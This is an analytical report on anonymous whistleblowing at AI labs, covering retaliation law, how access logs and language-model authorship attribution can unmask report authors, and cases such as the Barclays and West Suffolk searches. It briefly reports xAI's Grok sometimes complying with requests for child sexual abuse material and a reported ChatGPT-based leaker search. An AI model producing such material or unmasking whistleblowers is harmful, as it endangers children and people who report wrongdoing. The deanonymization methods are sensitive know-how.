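In an open letter on the right to warn about AI, current and former AI employees called for a "verifiably anonymous process" for reaching a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. None of these companies or laws provides all of that. SB 53 gives covered employees an anonymous way to report to the company, whose directors see the reports once a quarter. But it does nothing to make the anonymity verifiable, so employees have to trust their employer, or the firm that runs the hotline, to keep them anonymous.

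### Protection from retaliation and protection of identity

Most of these rules protect staff from punishment for reporting rather than from being identified. Anonymity can even make that protection harder to use, because an employee who complains of retaliation usually has to show a link between the report and what the employer did. There may be no such link if the employer didn't know who wrote the report.

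Under SB 53, the employee must first prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the protected activity was a contributing factor in the employer's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This second stage favours the employee, but someone who reported anonymously may never reach it.

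Farah's manager thinks there is a 69 per cent chance that she wrote the report about the filter. He takes her off the project and says that he is reorganising the team. When she objects, he says that he had no idea who wrote the report, which is true if knowing requires certainty. A court could still find that his strong suspicion played a part, but Farah would have to admit that she wrote the report and then find evidence that he suspected her, which she would not need if she had signed it.

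European law makes retaliation easier to prove. Once employees show that they made a report and suffered a detriment, courts must presume that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer has to show duly justified grounds for it. Employees don't have to prove what the employer knew. The employer could still argue that it didn't know who sent the report, so its decision must have had another cause. Employees also still have to come forward and prove that they sent the report, which is difficult if they took care to leave no trace. The newer channels happen to help with this, because being able to log in to the inbox attached to a report is good evidence of having sent it.

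Neither law deals well with an employer who punishes the wrong person. If Dev dismisses Chloe for a report that Ben wrote, SB 53's ban on retaliation does not obviously help her, because it protects an employee who has disclosed something and she has not. She would have to rely on other law. The Directive also protects colleagues connected with the person who reported, if they could suffer retaliation, and Chloe might qualify. But the presumption in favour of the employee is for people who can prove that they made a report, and Chloe denies making one.

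The Institute for Law & AI found a gap between two parts of California's SB 53 that can also affect anonymous reporters. Staff need only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, but to be protected from retaliation they need reasonable cause to believe that the report reveals a danger or a violation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry has used the channel properly, but the Act protects them only through anonymity. If the company identifies them, they have no claim under the Act's ban on retaliation.

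Even a strong claim may do little to deter a large company from retaliating. The Institute for Law & AI puts the state's maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million if a large developer fails to publish a required document. A lawsuit could cost the company more, since the employee may recover damages and legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. A company's own promise not to retaliate may protect staff less than the fine or a lawsuit. AIWI warns that American employment contracts usually let the employer dismiss staff at will, and that an internal policy does not create enforceable rights unless it explicitly says so.

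Rules that protect a reporter's identity apply before any retaliation happens and don't require anyone to prove a motive. In Europe, a compliance officer who passes on Ada's name has broken the law even if nobody ever punishes Ada. But such rules can bind only people who received information in confidence. Ben and Dev learned about the test at an ordinary meeting, months before there was a report to keep confidential, so these rules don't stop them from using what they remember about who was there to guess who reported it.

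## Can access records and writing style identify a report's author?

Ben and Dev can only use their memories to guess who wrote a report, but their employer also has records. A document system logs who opened each file, a calendar lists who accepted an invitation, and a chat channel has a list of members. In the case of the model that reached the internet, the manager could name the evaluator only because he held the access log. Anyone who can search all of a lab's records could do much the same for almost every incident.

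The logic of unsigned statements shows what follows if a reader knows who knew what, but not how the reader found out. At a lab, the reader can often find out from the logs. The reader also doesn't have to wait for colleagues to share what they know, because the logs already combine what each of them could have said about who opened a file or came to a meeting.

### How each detail removes possible authors

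A hypothetical lab has 2,000 staff. Forty of them opened a document about a failed safety test, twelve attended the meeting that approved the model's release, and three did both. An anonymous report arrives, and someone with access to the records tries to work out who could have written it.

| What the report mentions | Possible authors according to the records |
|---|---|
| Only that the lab is careless about safety | 2,000 |
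| A figure that appears only in the document | 40 |
| A remark that somebody made at the meeting | 12 |
| Both the figure and the remark | 3 |

If opening the document and attending the meeting were unrelated, we would expect less than one person to have done both (40 × 12 ÷ 2,000 = 0.24). Three people did both because they work on the same model. If the report had instead combined the figure with news from an unrelated department, only one person might well have had access to both. An author who mentions several things that a whole team knows is therefore harder to identify than one who mentions as many things from different parts of the company.

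Details that have nothing to do with the incident also shorten the list of possible authors. At a lab with 2,000 staff, a remark that fits only half of them, perhaps because it shows which office the author works in, removes 1,000 people. Eleven such remarks, if unrelated to each other, could reduce the list to about one person. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) measures risk to Reddit users in a similar way, by counting how many people on LinkedIn still match what an AI system has inferred from a user's posts. The risk grows as the system reads more posts, because it infers more about the user. A long report is riskier than a short one for the same reason.

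The records can also produce the wrong list. A log includes people who opened the document by mistake and never read it, and leaves out anyone who read it on a colleague's screen. If the log leaves out the author, none of the three people named in the last row wrote the report.

### OpenAI's reported search for leakers

In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff used a custom version of ChatGPT to look for employees who had leaked information to the press. The report, Palazzolo's *Source*, cited one unnamed person for this claim. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff gave the system the text of a news article. The system could read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It looked for files or channels that contained the published information and suggested possible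 sources by showing who had access to them.

The account comes only from that one person. It covers only OpenAI and concerns leaks to the press, not reports to a hotline. Nobody has shown that the search ever identified anyone, and The Decoder quotes no reply from OpenAI. But the technology is plausible. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that answers employees' questions using Slack messages and Google Docs, and a similar agent could run this kind of search.

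Such a system reveals more if it uses access logs than if it uses only permissions. Permissions show who could have opened a file, which may be hundreds of people at a large company, while access logs show who did open it. In the invented lab, 400 people might have had permission to read the document that forty opened. The headline of Palazzolo's article mentions access logs.

An employer could run the same search on a hotline report, since it already has the text. OpenAI could do this without breaking its promise about the hotline's metadata, though there is no evidence that it has. An AI search would remove an obstacle that used to protect authors. Before, a security officer who didn't understand a technical complaint would have had to ask around about which document it came from, and might not have bothered.

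### Restricted access

Labs also control who can open a document. OpenAI's "information tenting" limits employees to the projects they have clearance for, so fewer people can write about any one project.

Labs have a good security reason to limit who can open a document. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking into any given employee's account in a year, independently of the others. A document that all 2,000 employees can open then has about an 86 per cent chance of exposure. If only forty can open it, the chance is about 4 per cent. Labs do have secrets to protect, and they have had security lapses. In 2024 Digital Trends listed several at OpenAI, including a leak of user names and passwords and a bug that showed some customers' payment details to other customers. It also described the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written a memo about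 the threat to the company's secrets from countries such as China. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo.

The same restriction makes an author easier to identify. If the invented lab had limited its document to eight people, a report that mentioned only the document would have had eight possible authors instead of forty.

Restricted access also lets readers name a report's author by making them more certain about who *doesn't* know something. When staff share files freely, a manager can seldom be sure of this, because anyone might have come across the file or heard about it at lunch. Strict clearance with a complete log gives the manager much better grounds for ruling people out. It weakens staff anonymity just as much when a lab adopts it purely to keep out spies as when the aim is to catch leakers.

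### Finding an author from the text

Once access records have narrowed the candidates to a few people, an employer can compare the report with their earlier writing. Stylometry is the study of writing habits such as word choice, punctuation and sentence rhythm, often to identify who wrote something. It usually needs samples of each candidate's writing, and an employer may have years of email. Haining Wang's *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models* mentions writing on employers' devices as one of the traces that can identify people, and counts whistleblowers among those most at risk.

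Language models can use both these habits and what a text says about its author's life and interests. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on details of life and interests. They tested whether models could match two sets of writing or personal details from the same person. The models could decline to guess, so the main measure was recall at 90 per cent precision, the share of true matches found when nine in ten guesses were right.

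In one test, Lermen and colleagues used language models to search for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They had removed names and links from the accounts. At 90 per cent precision, the models found about 55 per cent of the true matches. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings, found 0.1 per cent.

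The other two datasets came from Reddit. When Lermen and colleagues split the activity of 9,781 people between a large film forum and several smaller ones, the models found only 8.5 per cent of the matches at the same precision. They did much better when people had written more, finding 3 per cent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The third test had 10,000 candidates and split people's comments into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart. The models matched about a third of users even at 99 per cent precision.

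Identifying an author is easier in a lab because there are far fewer candidates. In the Hacker News test, recall at 90 per cent precision rose to 82 per cent with 100 candidates and 90 per cent with ten. But the test used LinkedIn profiles, which list a person's jobs and schools, and forum accounts containing far more text than a two-paragraph report. The people in the test had also linked their accounts publicly, so they had probably not been careful to hide their identities. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for more careful people.

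Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, a paper at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, worked with single documents. Their system compares an anonymous text with small groups of others, keeps the likeliest matches from each group, and repeats this until a short list remains. They tested it on anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, from a collection of more than 147,000. Nine volunteers supplied 25 test cases and checked whether the system had found other reviews they had written. In this small sample, the system put at least one in its top five in 7 cases (28 per cent) and in its top twenty in 11 (44 per cent). Twenty random picks would have included one in about 0.1 per cent of cases.

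Zhang and Zhang also used workplace emails from Enron, an American energy company. When the emails came from only five people, the email the system ranked first was by the right person 80 per cent of the time. A match links two texts without naming their author, but an employer's copies of staff emails already have names on them.

### Models that need no samples

The newest models can sometimes name an author without any samples to compare. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of names. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, correctly identified who wrote 55 per cent of about 15,000 reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews and their authors' names had never been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. On a sample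 of 2,000 reviews, a list of the conference's 3,672 publicly named reviewers raised its accuracy from 55 to 76 per cent. It could not have scored above 84 per cent, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

The model did this by recognising people whose other writing it had seen in training. Desai and colleagues had it separately rate its familiarity with each reviewer. It identified none of the reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar, but correctly attributed 76 per cent of the reviews by those it gave the highest rating. Many researchers at AI labs publish papers and review for conferences like this one, so they are probably at similar risk. A security engineer who has published nothing is much safer from this method.

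Longer texts are also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified the writer for 14 per cent of short stories under 500 words and 43 per cent of those over 4,000 words. Ada's two paragraphs would be at the short end. But a short text may be enough to identify someone who publishes a lot. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that one of its writers repeated the result with part of a book from 2019. This is weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the book.

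Piper's failed tests may be more relevant to a lab. Claude couldn't name friends of hers who publish little under their own names. When she gave it something a friend had written in a group chat, it guessed two other people in the chat, including Piper. She thinks friends pick up one another's writing habits. A reader of the article suggested instead that the model guesses Piper because she is known for giving models this test. On either explanation, a model given an anonymous report from a close-knit team might name the colleague with the popular blog, even if someone else wrote it.

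An investigator could reduce such errors by ignoring names the model gives with low confidence. On the public texts in the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 was right 87 per cent of the time when it put its confidence at 25 per cent or more. Its explanations are less reliable. Piper found that the reasons models gave for naming her were often nonsense, even when the name was right. A manager who already suspects someone might find a well-written explanation convincing even if it had nothing to do with how the model chose the name.

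### How much applies to one report and a few dozen colleagues

The test closest to a lab's situation comes from research on AI writing assistants. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained two systems on the past emails of 20 Enron employees, then used them to identify which of the 20 had written each of 80 other emails. A system that counts short sequences of letters and words was right 94 per cent of the time, and a neural network more sensitive to style was right 71 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time. Some of the systems' success came from names at the end of emails. Without sign-offs and quoted text, their accuracy fell to about 85 and 58 per cent.

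These are high figures for short messages. The texts in the study averaged 190 words, close to the length of a brief hotline report. But each system compared emails with other emails, and people write differently when they make a formal complaint. An employee's emails also tend to be about that employee's job, which helps a system tell a trader from a lawyer by subject matter alone. Zhang and Zhang's email results may also be too high because they told their model to look at greetings and sign-offs, which an anonymous report is unlikely to have.

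Subject matter is much less useful once access records have narrowed the list of suspects, because everyone left on it knows about the same incident. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model only the title and abstract of a scientific paper and asked which of five researchers had written it. The model's first choice was right 42 per cent of the time when the other four worked in the same field. Human researchers were right 11 per cent of the time, but this is a poor baseline because a random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time.

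Gloire and Mitra also had the model shortlist candidates, adding names until they accounted for half of its confidence. When the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, the shortlist had about two names and included the author 84 per cent of the time. With the most closely matched experts, it had almost three names on average and included the author about 51 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a random shortlist of that length would have. Newer models may distinguish close colleagues better than this older one did. But the result suggests that Ada, Ben and Chloe, who do the same job and saw the same test, would be hard to tell apart from a report's content alone.

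Writing style could still distinguish between the few remaining candidates, and even weak evidence matters when there are so few. If a comparison of style makes one person four times as likely as each of the others to be the author, that person's probability is about 0.2 per cent among 2,000 employees and 67 per cent among three. Writing style is therefore most dangerous to an author when combined with access records.

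None of these studies tested that combination. None compared a single workplace complaint with the emails and chat messages of a few dozen colleagues who all knew the same facts, or checked how often such a comparison would accuse the wrong person. The published results show that an author shouldn't count on being unrecognisable, but they don't provide an error rate that an employer could rely on.

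### Does rewriting hide the author?

People can disguise their writing style. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) cites a 2012 study by Brennan and colleagues, which found that people could evade systems that identify authors and, with less success, imitate another writer. An author can now ask a language model to rewrite the text.

Malik and Awan tested this by having a small language model rewrite the Enron emails for clarity and professionalism. The accuracy of the style-sensitive system fell from 71 to 19 per cent, while the system that counts letters and words fell only from 94 to 65 per cent. When sign-offs and quoted text were removed, the counting system still identified the right person out of 20 in about 55 per cent of the rewritten emails. Correcting only grammar and spelling had little effect on its accuracy.

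Both systems were trained only on original emails, so one also trained on rewritten text might do better. On the other hand, the rewriting model was told to improve the text, not to hide who wrote it, and the loss of personal style was a side effect.

Desai and colleagues asked a model, Gemini 4 Argon, to rewrite texts to disguise the author while keeping the meaning. They then asked Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 to identify who had written each text. For private peer reviews, accuracy fell from about 41 to 15 per cent after rewriting. For scientific papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35 to 31 per cent. Rewriting also gave little protection to authors whom the model knew well. Out of 34 stories by these authors, Opus 5.5 identified 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Desai and colleagues did not report this test for Fable 5.2, the most accurate model they tested, so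 rewriting may give less protection against the best current models.

Rewriting can also create new clues. A draft that an employee pastes into the company's own AI assistant may end up in another log. An author doesn't need a company system, though, because Malik and Awan's main rewriting model was small enough to run on a personal computer and removed about as much of the style as commercial assistants did. A reader may also notice the rewriting. In a test by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 detected AI wording in 81 per cent of texts in which a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or edited the prose. AI wording would do little to identify the author at a lab where everyone uses AI to write. If few people there do, it would suggest that the author took care to hide, and readers could then consider who would have been that careful.

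Disguising a report's writing style could also throw suspicion on somebody else. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, asked it to imitate that Reddit user, and then asked the same model who had written the imitations. Of 166 users who were familiar to the model and whom it had already identified from real comments, 74 were named as the author of at least one of the two imitations of them. Anyone at a lab who has written a lot in public could become the apparent author of someone else's report, whether or not the real author intended it.

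Even if a report's writing style is perfectly disguised, its facts can still identify the author. Malik and Awan found that rewriting news articles lowered the style-sensitive system's accuracy only from 71 to 70 per cent, because each journalist covered a particular subject and the subject was enough to identify them. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) similarly argues that when names and other direct identifiers are removed from a text, readers can use background knowledge to recover them. At the invented lab, the records leave three possible authors for a report that contains both the figure from the document and the remark from the meeting, however it is worded. To bring the number back up to forty, the author would have to leave out the remark, which may be the only evidence that the people who approved the release knew about the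 failed test.

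## What has happened to people who reported anonymously?

There is little systematic evidence on how often employers identify people who report anonymously. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) note that only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing exist, so they built their own dataset. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project and one from Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent up to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports.

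Only four of the 30 are known to have sought anonymity. Chelsea Manning gave documents to WikiLeaks, Reality Winner gave one to The Intercept, Thomas Tamm spoke to The New York Times, and someone leaked the Panama Papers. All four were anonymous at first, but Manning and Winner were later identified. Beri and Baker don't count Tamm's anonymity as broken, because he had told the reporters that they didn't have to go to jail to protect him. His name is public, though, so only the Panama Papers source is still unknown.

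Two of these four people were identified, but four cases are far too few to estimate a rate. Even if they were a random sample of anonymous authors, the true share identified could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. All four went to journalists or WikiLeaks, so we can't use their cases to judge hotlines.

Of the 30 people in the dataset, between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation (the sources leave some cases unclear), and between 20 and 30 per cent lost their jobs unfairly. As 26 of the 30 are not known to have sought anonymity, these figures mostly show what people who report risk if they are identified.

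Half of the 30 first reported inside their own organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually went outside it. Someone who complains internally and then reports anonymously outside the organisation may be recognised from the earlier complaint.

### Authors who never become cases

Any list of known cases will overstate how often employers identify people who report anonymously, because those who stay hidden seldom get onto it. Suppose that 1,000 people report anonymously and their employers identify 100 of them. Suppose also that half of those 100 end up on a public list, because a named person makes a better news story, compared with 5 per cent of the other 900. The list then has 50 identified people and 45 unidentified ones. A researcher using it would conclude that employers identify 53 per cent of people who report anonymously, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

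Beri and Baker think their 13 per cent figure understates how many whistleblowers seek anonymity, since both of their lists consist of famous cases. Their sample also includes only people whose reports had some effect.

But a list of known cases can also miss people whose employers identified them. A manager who works out who wrote a hotline report can move that person to a duller project and give another reason, and the person may never learn why. Larger collections of reports exist, but the organizations that hold them try to protect the people who reported. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and outsiders can't check how often an employer guessed who had sent one.

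### Six unnamed signatories

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024. Seven gave their names. Four signed as "Anonymous, currently OpenAI" and two as "Anonymous, formerly OpenAI".

We can roughly estimate how many people the second label could refer to. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and AIWI, citing a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this had bound more than 500 former employees. If a reader considered 500 people equally likely, each would have a 0.4 per cent chance of being one of the two unnamed signatories. The first label could refer to anyone who worked at OpenAI at the time, except people the reader could rule out on other grounds. With 1,000 employees, a round number chosen for illustration, each would again have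 a 0.4 per cent chance.

The text of the letter hardly shortens either list, because the signatories described no particular incident and anybody at OpenAI could have known everything they wrote. Ada's report about the missing test result, by contrast, could come only from someone who knew the result.

Knowing who had a motive to sign narrows the lists much more. Suppose an OpenAI employee had heard forty colleagues voice worries like those in the letter, and assumed that the four current employees who signed anonymously were among them. Each of the forty would then have a 10 per cent chance of being a signatory. The employee could also rule out anyone who had already criticised the company in public, since they would have had little reason to hide their name. Whoever collected the signatures may have known all six names, in which case the six were anonymous only to the public, and the organisers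 were keeping their names confidential.

Former employees had money at stake as well as their careers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the named signatories, had put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. The company backed down after press coverage.

In July 2026, two years after publication, the letter's website still listed all six as anonymous. This suggests that none of them has chosen to come forward, but it doesn't show whom OpenAI's managers suspect.

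### AI insiders who went to journalists

AIWI tracked 30 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people spoke anonymously to the press about technology companies. Of the 16 that concerned AI safety, seven were about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes all 16, and the table gives five examples.

| Story | Unnamed sources | What followed, according to AIWI |
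|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cut safety testing from months to days (April 2025) | Eight people familiar with the testing, including one tester of the o3 model | The evaluation group METR supported the account, and members of Congress took an interest |
| Meta's rules allowed "sensual" chatbot conversations with children (August 2025) | One Meta employee | Meta confirmed and revised the rules, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation |
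| Users asked xAI's Grok for child sexual abuse material, and it sometimes complied (September 2025) | More than 30 current and former workers who labelled data | Criminal investigations in France and Malaysia, and regulatory action in Britain and Australia |
| OpenAI became reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms (December 2025) | Four people familiar with the matter | Wide press coverage |
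| Safety staff had repeatedly warned xAI's managers that its tools could enable child abuse images (February 2026) | More than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI | French police raided xAI's offices days later |

Some of the outcomes in the last column would probably have happened without the stories, although AIWI presents them as results. French police, for example, are unlikely to have planned a raid in the few days after an article appeared. The Meta case is stronger evidence that a story had an effect, because the company changed the document that the source had exposed.

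Some sources worked outside AI labs. A former Pentagon official gave the account of how xAI won a Pentagon contract, and federal employees were among the sources for a story about the use of Grok to monitor government staff. One of the OpenAI stories relied largely on people who gave their names.

The descriptions of the sources also differ in how much they reveal. "A Meta employee" could be almost anyone at a very large company. Readers didn't need to know the source's job because the rules themselves proved the story, although Meta could presumably check who had opened the document. "One tester of the o3 model" makes the source more credible but fits far fewer people. If the story includes a detail that only testers knew, the other seven sources do little to hide the tester.

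None of AIWI's sixteen entries mentions an employer identifying an unnamed source. AIWI warns that anonymity can be "investigated, narrowed, and in some cases reversed", but its example is OpenAI's reported search for leakers, and nobody has shown that the search found anyone. AIWI relied on public information and did not contact the companies, so it would have missed cases where an employer identified a source without disclosing it.

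AIWI also says that anonymous reporting is outpacing named reporting, because it found sixteen anonymous cases in one year and only six named ones in almost a decade. This comparison is weak because AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published only 22, so the number of each kind depends partly on which cases it chose.

### How a journalist can merge several accounts

In November 2026, Mills reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release. She drew on more than two dozen people and attributed most of the story to "sources" as a group, some inside the two companies and some outside. The only unnamed person she quoted at length is "one researcher", whose employer she didn't name.

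Merging accounts in this way stops readers from combining details to identify a source. In the invented lab of 2,000 people, only three could have written a report containing both a figure from the document and a remark from the meeting. If a journalist with many sources prints the same two details, different people could have supplied them, so the figure has forty possible sources and the remark has twelve.

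A story that merges several sources' accounts also hides their writing styles, because the journalist writes most of the text. The researcher Mills quoted contributed about fifty words, on a subject that people across the field discuss.

Merging accounts protects sources, but readers can't tell how many sources support each claim or how close any of them is to the models. Merging also can't hide someone who supplies a fact that only two or three people knew. Mills's story is mostly about opinions and general problems, which are much easier to blend than an account of one omitted test result, like Ada's. The Mills story is too recent to show whether its sources will stay hidden.

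### The Barclays letters

Official findings show in more detail how employers search for anonymous authors. The two searches below are well documented because regulators and health officials investigated them. Those investigations might never have happened if either employer had found its author quickly and quietly.

In June 2016 a member of Barclays' board received a letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer claimed to be a long-term shareholder and complained about the bank's hiring of an executive. The letter raised personal matters from the executive's past and questioned how Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, had dealt with them when the two men worked for another company. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, later investigated how Staley responded to the letter.

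According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2018), Staley believed that some of the claims about the executive's past were true. He inferred that the letter's author had worked with him and the executive at their former employer and was not at Barclays. Staley sent the letter to a friend who had worked with both men, and discussed it with another. He wanted them to support the executive if the letter became public, but they might also have recognised its author.

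A second letter with similar complaints reached Barclays' New York office three days after the first and claimed to come from a group of employees. Staley thought that the same people had probably written both. He searched only for the author of the first, who claimed to be a shareholder, because the bank's whistleblowing policy protected employees but not shareholders. The PRA faulted this reasoning because employees might have written both letters, and a search for one author could expose the other. If an employee did write as "John Q. Public", the disguise misled Staley about who the author was but also made him think he was free to search.

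On 28 June Staley asked the bank's security team to find the author. Senior colleagues advised him against it the next day, and he stopped. On 8 July the compliance department told him that the complaints about the hiring process appeared unsubstantiated. He wrongly took this to mean that the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing, and told the security team that he had clearance to resume the search.

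The letter gave no name, and its description of its writer was false or unhelpful, but by 27 July the team's contacts in the United States had supplied the date, time, place and price of its postage. The team then asked for video of the purchase, which could have shown the sender's face, but couldn't get it. On 3 August it told Staley that it had failed to identify the author.

The PRA and Britain's other main financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, fined Staley a total of £642,430 (Morrison, 2018, *Barclays boss Jes Staley fined over £600,000*). The PRA placed his breach towards the lower end of the scale, but said the harm to whistleblowing at the bank would have been high if he had succeeded. New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $15 million (BBC, *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*). Barclays' own investigators had found the allegations in the letters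 unsubstantiated, but this did not excuse the search.

The Bank of England announced that Barclays also had to tell British regulators each year, until the end of 2020, about any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. California's SB 53 has no such requirement.

### The West Suffolk letter

In October 2018 a man whose wife had died at West Suffolk Hospital, in the east of England, received an anonymous letter from "Operating Theatre Staff". The writer blamed an anaesthetist for giving her the wrong fluid, said the anaesthetist had once injected himself with drugs while in charge of a patient, and suspected a cover-up. The anaesthetist had injected himself, in November 2017, but he was not responsible for the mistake with the fluid.

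*West Suffolk Review* (Outram, 2021), an independent review for the health service, examined the hospital's attempt to find the letter's author. The directors believed they had dealt with both matters properly, so they concluded the letter was malicious. They also knew that several senior anaesthetists had objected to how they had handled the self-injection. They assumed the author had looked up the widower's address in the patient's electronic records, so they began by checking the access logs.

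| How the hospital narrowed its list | People left | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| They had opened the part of the records that showed the address | 201 | The address was also on paper records and sticky labels, and some computers had a shared login |
| "Further analysis" | 131 | Nobody could tell Outram what the criteria were |
| They knew about the events in the letter, had no clear reason to open the records, or a colleague had named them | 7 | Most staff in anaesthetics and operating theatres had probably heard about the self-injection |
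| A handwriting comparison | 1 | The expert compared samples from only five people |

Four of the seven had raised concerns about the anaesthetist. Two could not have posted the letter in Peterborough, where it was postmarked, because one was abroad and the other was at home recovering from surgery. The manager who interviewed the suspects did not know this when he started.

Police had found fingerprints on the envelope, so the hospital asked the seven for theirs. One agreed, and the prints did not match. The other six refused, and the hospital warned them that failing to explain a refusal could be evidence against them.

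The hospital came to suspect a consultant whom Outram calls Dr C. She had complained about the self-injection to the medical director, the chief executive and the chair of the board. In January 2019, before the hospital had interviewed anyone, a director sent a handwriting expert an envelope that had held a petition started by Dr C. Seven months later the expert received samples from five suspects. He concluded that it was "more likely than not" that Dr C had addressed the widower's envelope. That finding is the fourth of the five levels on his scale. The hospital added the letter to a disciplinary case it had already opened against her.

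Outram objects that other people among the 201 might have matched just as well. Suppose, using invented figures, that the true author's writing would look this similar 80 per cent of the time, and an innocent person's 10 per cent of the time. If the author is certainly one of five equally likely suspects, a suspect whose writing matches is about 67 per cent likely to be the author. If the author could equally be any of the 201, about twenty innocent colleagues would match too, and the probability falls to about 4 per cent. The 67 per cent figure holds only if the author is one of the five suspects, and the hospital had no good reason to think so.

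Dr C hired her own handwriting expert, who concluded that the handwriting on the envelope was not hers. Outram also believes that she didn't write the letter, partly because she had complained so openly. When somebody posted it, two members of the board were taking her concerns seriously, so she had little reason to write to a widower. The outside investigator in the disciplinary case concluded the opposite, treating her persistence as evidence against her. Employees who object in public may be more likely than others to report, but less likely to do so anonymously.

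The hospital never established who wrote the letter, and Outram thinks doing so would have been impossible. The search mainly harmed people who were never shown to have written it. When Outram interviewed the seven suspects more than a year later, all but one were still angry and upset. Dr C spent about six months of 2019 on sick leave. The hospital dropped the case against her about 20 months after opening it.

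England's health inspectors lowered the hospital's rating from "Outstanding" to "Requires Improvement" in January 2020, noting that some staff were afraid to raise concerns. After Outram's review appeared, the chair of the hospital's board resigned and took "personal accountability" for the failings, the Bury Mercury reported. Most of the executives Outram interviewed could not imagine asking staff for fingerprints again, but three still thought they had been right to try to find the author.

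## How can a report be investigated without exposing its author?

An employer can expose a report's author by investigating the report, even without trying to identify them. Someone has to ask questions, collect documents and perhaps fix the problem, and each step can give colleagues who know about the incident a clue to who reported it. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) counts such legitimate steps among the ways a complaint can leak, and calls leaks "inevitable even under ideal governance".

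### What an investigation gives away

Suppose Ada had been more cautious and written only that a risk report left out a bad test result. The compliance officer couldn't check this without more detail, so the two would exchange messages through the hotline's inbox. The figures in the table are invented.

| What the author tells the officer | What it shows about the author | Possible authors |
|---|---|---|
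| A risk report leaves out a bad test result | Can open evaluation results | 40 |
| The name of the model | Works on that model | 15 |
| "I saw the result presented" | Came to the meeting | 3 |
| A copy of the test's output | Downloaded the file | 1 |

Each answer the author gives the investigating officer makes the report easier to check, but also makes the author easier to identify. Even if the officer doesn't want to know who wrote the report, anyone who later compares the case file with the download records can work it out.

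An inbox also links messages that would otherwise be separate. In the earlier example, twelve people knew about an incident, five knew about a planned release and only two knew about both. An author could hide by sending the two facts separately, but if both arrive through one inbox, the officer knows they have a single author, and only two people remain. Timing can narrow the list too. If the author usually replies within a day but once takes nine days, the officer might notice who was on holiday. California's required monthly updates add to this timing pattern by giving the author a regular reason to log in.

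The officer's questions to other people can reveal as much as the author's answers. If the officer asks Dev why a particular result is missing, Dev learns that somebody reported it, even without seeing the report. If the lab then adds the result to the risk report, Ben and Chloe can also guess that somebody reported it.

An officer can avoid some of this by asking the author only for what the company's records don't contain. Instead of asking Ada for the test's output, the officer could collect every result for every model in the risk report and compare them with the text. This takes longer, but it creates no new download in Ada's name and doesn't show Dev which result prompted the search. The officer can also choose an expert who knows less about the team. AIWI could not tell from OpenAI's policy whether the subject-matter experts who review safety concerns work for the company. An outsider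 would need more explanation than Ben, but wouldn't know who came to the meeting.

These precautions are limited because a report that nobody can check is unlikely to change anything. The remedies below are meant to protect the author in other ways.

### Complaints that nobody made

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models the problem as a game with three players, such as a factory's head office, a supervisor who may be mistreating staff, and a worker who knows about it. The supervisor can threaten to punish the worker if head office steps in. If head office steps in only after a complaint, the supervisor knows that the worker complained, and can aim the threat only at workers who speak up. A head office that responds too readily to complaints therefore stops receiving them. The solution is for head office to step in sometimes when nobody has complained.

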